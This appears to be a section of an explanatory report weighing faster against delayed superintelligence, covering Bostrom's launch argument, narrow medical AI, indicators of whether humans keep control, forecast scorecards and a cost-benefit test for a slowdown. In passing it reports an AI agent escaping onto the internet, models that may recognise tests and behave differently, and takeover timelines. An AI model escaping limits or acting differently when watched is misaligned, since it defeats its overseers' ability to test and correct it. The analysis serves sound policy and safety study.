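People who are dying now haven't consented to a delay. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner. Jones likewise finds that poor people would accept more risk in return for higher living standards. But a patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own life, whereas superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

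Bostrom has answered some objections of this kind. In his paper, he argues that old people who care about their grandchildren may want a later launch, but young people who care about their parents and grandparents may want an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. He also writes that the calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. In reply to other critics online, he has said that he would not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view overall, and that he treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament" of ethical views. He added that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future, so his assumption is closer to real politics than equal concern for all future people would be.

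That is a reasonable defence of studying the person-affecting view, but most people probably hold a view somewhere in between. They care most about the people they know, but would also be horrified if humanity ended. Even moderate concern about humanity ending makes delay much easier to justify. Someone who considers the loss of humanity's future as bad as the death of everyone now alive would accept a year's delay if it cut a 20% risk by 0.3 percentage points, half the 0.6 points needed when only people now alive count.

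The figures for longer lives are also doubtful. In the model, everyone gets rejuvenation as soon as superintelligence arrives, with no wait for trials or delivery. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's original model is eight months. It would be almost 11 years if superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360 and nothing else changed.

An average also doesn't show who benefits. Bostrom notes that the 97% could be the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone dies. If superintelligence killed 97% of humanity and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, so the launch would pass his first test even though hardly anyone would call it a success.

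Some people think that about seventy years make a full life, so extra centuries are worth little. They would prefer a later launch, since the young could lose most of a normal life in a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that life looks less attractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

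He also warns that pauses can go wrong. Developers might continue in secret or move to less careful countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and training methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A failed pause could lead to deaths without making anyone safer, so supporters can't assume that a year of delay produces a year of useful safety research.

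### Must patients wait for superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity can wait to build superintelligence without losing its benefits forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own. But they think rushing to build them would kill the patients it was meant to save. They would rather people work on ordinary medical research, narrow AI for medicine, and preserving the brains of the dead until doctors learn to revive them.

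Brain preservation is the weakest of these suggestions, because nobody has revived a preserved human brain. But a patient who would accept a large risk of extinction for a small chance of immortality should at least be interested in preservation, since it endangers nobody else.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a fuller case for narrow AI in *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He wants governments to ban these systems and let companies build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three qualities or has strict limits on what it can do. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, played the board game Go better than any human but couldn't do anything else. Aguirre argues that medicine already has plenty of gifted researchers and needs better tools for them more than it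 needs millions of artificial geniuses.

He admits that cures would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost". But he says that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still get to enjoy it. That is true if the wait is short, but at today's death rate, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during a thirty-year wait.

Specialised systems have already achieved a lot. AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein shape that might take months or years to work out in a laboratory. Google DeepMind trained it for a few weeks on hardware roughly equal to 100 to 200 graphics chips, so a limit on training runs that use tens of thousands of chips wouldn't have affected it.

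In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to recognise ones that stop bacteria from growing. It picked out a compound they named halicin, which cured mice of infections that were resistant to many antibiotics. Narrow AI can also help patients directly. In 2023 Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 80,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 20% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

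None of this comes close to Amodei's century of biology in a decade. These systems work on questions people have chosen, using data people have already collected. A general AI system doing research could also look for new questions and work out why an experiment failed. The AI models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 were general, which suggests that general reasoning can reach results that specialised tools don't.

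This is the best argument against relying on narrow AI, but it is less convincing for medicine than for mathematics, because even a superintelligence would have to wait for clinical trials. Patients might therefore lose fairly little over the next ten years by doing without superintelligence, especially if governments reform those trials. Over several decades they could lose much more, because a superintelligence might find whole classes of treatment that people using narrow AI would miss.

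If frontier development slowed, people could also keep using the general models they already have. The AI tool that improved clinical officers' decisions in Kenya ran on a model from 2024. Much of the work of putting such models to good use in clinics remains to be done.

Narrow AI isn't automatically safe. A system that is very good at designing viruses could help someone start a pandemic, even if it can do little else. Keep The Future Human says only that such tools are "probably" manageable, and calls for strict controls on releasing the dangerous ones.

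The more lives safer AI can save, the fewer people will die because superintelligence is delayed. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly every death, and people could prevent a share *n* of those deaths without it, using narrow AI, existing models and ordinary medicine. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.75% × (1 − *n*) of the people alive.

| Share of lives people could save anyway (*n*) | Lives a year's delay costs | Cut in a 20% risk that would justify it |
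|---|---|---|
| None | 62 million | 0.60 points |
| 25% | 46 million | 0.45 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.30 points |
| 75% | 16 million | 0.15 points |

Existing knowledge alone could bring *n* to a little over 25% if it reached everyone who needed it. It doesn't yet, so the share people would save in practice is much smaller. Governments could raise that share by paying for clinics and faster trials, neither of which requires a more capable model.

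Bostrom's own reasoning supports doing this before superintelligence arrives. He considers a case in which people become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. He writes that waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might then make sense, because most people alive today could still expect to live to see it.

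## What evidence would show which expectation is right?

An observation is evidence that humans will keep control, rather than lose it, only to the extent that it is more likely if they keep control, and vice versa. An event that both sides considered equally likely favours neither, however dramatic it is.

### A worked example

Suppose an outside evaluator might object to a company's profitable model during the coming year, and the company might respond by halting the model for three months. The numbers here are invented. Both sides think there is a 50% chance that the evaluator objects. If it does, people who expect humans to keep control of the pace of AI think there is an 80% chance that the company will halt the model, and people who expect humans to lose control think the chance is 20%.

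| What happens | Chance if people keep command | Chance if they are losing it | New confidence in continued command, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator objects and the company halts the model | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| The evaluator objects and the company carries on | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| The evaluator never objects | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A halt is four times as likely if people will stay in control as if they won't, so seeing one multiplies the odds that they will by four. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would end at 50%. A year in which nobody objects doesn't change the odds, although the company may be tempted to present it as a good record.

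How strongly a halt counts as evidence depends heavily on its circumstances. If the company had a better model ready to sell, both sides would have expected it to withdraw the old one. If a rival was about to overtake it, pessimists would find the halt much harder to explain. Two companies that halt their models under the same court order provide little more evidence than one, so multiplying the odds by four twice would be a mistake.

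Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought applied this kind of reasoning to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the finding counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace, because on that view the pace could easily have doubled by now. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but that it "could still go either way".

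### Seven indicators

| Indicator | If people keep command | If they are losing it | Hard to explain | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | It levels off, or people slow it when they choose to | It keeps rising, even when people try to slow it | For pessimists: AI does all the research and the pace still levels off | About doubled at Anthropic, no significant speed-up reported by Google DeepMind in October |
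| Time from a fault to a stop | It falls faster than AI agents speed up | Agents speed up faster than it falls | For optimists: operators see a fault and can't stop the system | OpenAI's alarm came almost ten weeks after its agents' first message |
| Restraint when a rival leads | Companies keep their limits | Companies drop their limits | For pessimists: a company holds back for a year while rivals overtake it | Delays of weeks, not yet tested by a lost lead |
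| Power of outside evaluators | They can stop a model, and do | They can only watch and advise | For pessimists: a leading company obeys an order to halt its best model | Access at Anthropic, but no power to halt |
| International limits | States accept inspections and comply | States make declarations or cheat | For pessimists: China and the United States inspect each other's data centres and find no cheating | No state has accepted a limit |
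| Understanding of approved work | Reviewers can explain it and find its faults | Approval becomes a formality | For optimists: experts miss most of the faults that testers planted | OpenAI's staff can't always tell whether a model thinks it is in training |
| Health and poverty | They improve while people can still stop AI | They lag far behind AI's abilities | For pessimists: cures and incomes spread quickly under working regulators | No fully approved AI-designed drug as of October, and a flat world poverty rate |

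Restraint under pressure, binding evaluators and verified limits are the most informative of these, because each requires somebody to give up something valuable. The speed of AI research is less informative than the attention it gets would suggest, since people could keep control of a fast-moving technology if they had a reliable way to slow it, and could lose control of a slow-moving one by coming to depend on it. Trends in health and poverty are better evidence of when the benefits will arrive than of who is in control.

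Companies could start measuring how well people understand AI systems' work now, by planting known errors in it and recording what share of them reviewers catch before approving it. If that share falls while reviewers approve more work, people are losing control in the way that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, even if every AI system follows instructions.

### How the forecasts have done

*AI 2027* made dated predictions so that people could check them. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%. It also admitted that some predictions had been wrong, since China had not merged its AI projects and a survey had shown no rise in how much AI was on the public's mind.

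METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

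The new five-month figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one measure, AI's contribution to the speed of research, while the earlier grades averaged many. In August, a closely related measure was well behind the others. Such a change, from far behind to well ahead in under three months, probably means that this contribution is hard to measure, even if research did speed up. The forecasters had also thought such a result very unlikely, which counts against their model but is also a reason to suspect that METR's estimate is too high.

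The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of it happening by 2050.

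| Forecast | When made | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals in late 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
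| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (expert panel) | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI speeds up AI progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026 (AI Futures Project's most aggressive model) | August 2026 | Under 4% | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, if METR is right |

*AI 2027* overestimated progress on one test and slightly underestimated revenue. The panel's prediction for the end of the year had nearly come true before the survey closed. Its median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If task length doubled every four months, as METR's 50% time horizon has, it would rise from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months. The panel has probably underestimated the speed of progress on software tests. But a model can pass longer tests and still be poor at most professional work, so the panel's 2050 date could be too late by much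 less than this error suggests.

The AGI question also requires experts to predict what other experts will think, and answers to such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of an earlier question of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Checking these forecasts would not directly show whether humans can control the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed AI down and 2027 passed without automated researchers, the forecast would not have failed, and the slowdown would be strong evidence that humans still control the pace. *AI 2027* could also be right about how fast AI develops but wrong about whether people can stop it.

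### Where the two camps now disagree

Members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none, according to their joint statement in Asterisk. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. We therefore mostly can't use record test scores or embarrassing mistakes to determine which view is right.

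Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's proofs of famous mathematical conjectures in 2026 already make that look wrong, if mathematics counts as science. But since both camps made the same prediction, this evidence doesn't favour either.

That agreement has since ended, because Kokotajlo's group now expects automated researchers in 2027. This makes the next thirteen months much more informative than the last thirteen. To use invented numbers again, say one camp puts the chance of automated researchers by the end of 2027 at 70% and the other puts it at 5%. If they arrive, the odds that the first camp is right rise by a factor of 14. If they don't, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the odds that the second camp is right rise by a factor of about three.

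Even automated research would not settle the matter for Narayanan. He said in his July keynote that recursive self-improvement could mean anything from an automated search for better settings to replacing all the world's AI researchers. He expects the near-term kind to improve things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, but not creativity. He also reported that AI agents' accuracy had risen dramatically in about two years, while their reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. His view would be seriously weakened if companies automated their research and AI then quickly became both reliable and good at work that nobody can easily check.

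Forecasters can make the results of such tests harder to explain away by saying beforehand what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which forecast AGI by 2027, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong.

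### Why the evidence can mislead

Optimists and pessimists can both rightly cite OpenAI's pause in September, because it bears on two questions. Pessimists can point to the AI agent that escaped onto the internet, which is evidence about whether AI systems respect limits. Optimists can point to the company's decision to stop its best models at real cost, which is evidence about whether people can stop AI systems, at least briefly.

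History is no easier to use as evidence. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten remarked that past examples of cooperation or cheating persuade only people who already expect that behavior. The reader suggested asking which conditions lead to each, and whether those conditions hold now. That is better than trading examples, though people can disagree about the conditions too.

**Quiet periods.** A long run without serious incidents can also make control look more complete than it is. If a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no serious misconduct, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 agents each doing one similar task could still produce about 300 serious cases. The calculation also assumes that real work resembles the tests. If models can recognise tests, another thousand clean results would provide almost no further evidence of how they behave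 in real work.

Even the people with the best access to the evidence sometimes can't agree on what it shows. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence would let more people examine it, but might not settle the argument.

### Evidence that arrives too late

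In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic had already met it. METR's finding that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning line came out almost four months later, on 5 November.

Four months is not long for a careful investigation, but a warning leaves less time to act when AI progresses faster. Suppose a clear warning sign appears when AI, at its old pace, would escape human control in twelve months. Evaluators need four months to confirm the sign, and governments need six more to make companies stop, so development halts with two months to spare. If AI progresses twice as fast but the institutions take just as long, AI escapes control six months after the sign, four months before the halt. These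 numbers are invented too, but any fixed delay in noticing and acting causes the same problem.

The most convincing evidence that humans had lost control of the pace of AI would be a serious attempt to stop its development that failed, but that evidence would come too late to help them keep control. People could learn some of the same things earlier from a drill. For example, every frontier company could stop training for a week, starting on a date that a government chose at short notice, while inspectors checked compliance. A refusal or a failed inspection would be alarming, but there would still be time to respond. A successful drill would prove less, because a company willing to pause for a week might still refuse to pause for a year.

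### Acting before the question is settled

How sure people need to be before they act depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that people will otherwise lose command with disastrous results. Let *r* be the share of that danger a slowdown would remove, *H* the harm of the disaster and *C* the cost of slowing down. A slowdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If losing control would do 20 times as much harm as a slowdown, and the slowdown would halve the danger, then it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 10%. Someone who is 85% confident that humans will stay in control should therefore support it. But if the slowdown would remove only a tenth of the danger, perhaps because rivals would carry on, *p* has to exceed 50%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they differ on how much it would help.

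Some people think there is already enough evidence to justify a pause. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide one, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. People who accept that timeline can't wait another year for more evidence, because a takeover could happen first.

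The case against acting on weak evidence is also serious. The formula can justify almost any restriction if someone makes *H* large enough, so it also needs evidence for *p* and *r*. Those estimates are unstable. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In 2025, his forecasts had moved later. A government that halted AI development because of such a forecast might delay medicines without preventing any harm. If the danger then didn't appear, voters would be less likely to believe the next warning, which might be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures can themselves do harm.

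These objections are much weaker against measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, especially those that produce better evidence. In their joint statement, both camps support independent audits during training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which even the sceptics think would be dangerous.

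None of these measurements slows AI development. A government that waits for better evidence needs to have the legal power and the inspectors to act on it before the evidence comes. It could decide in advance which results would trigger a halt, such as a failed drill or a sustained tripling of the pace of research. Companies would then find it harder to reinterpret a bad result, but they would have a reason to keep the measured number just below the threshold.
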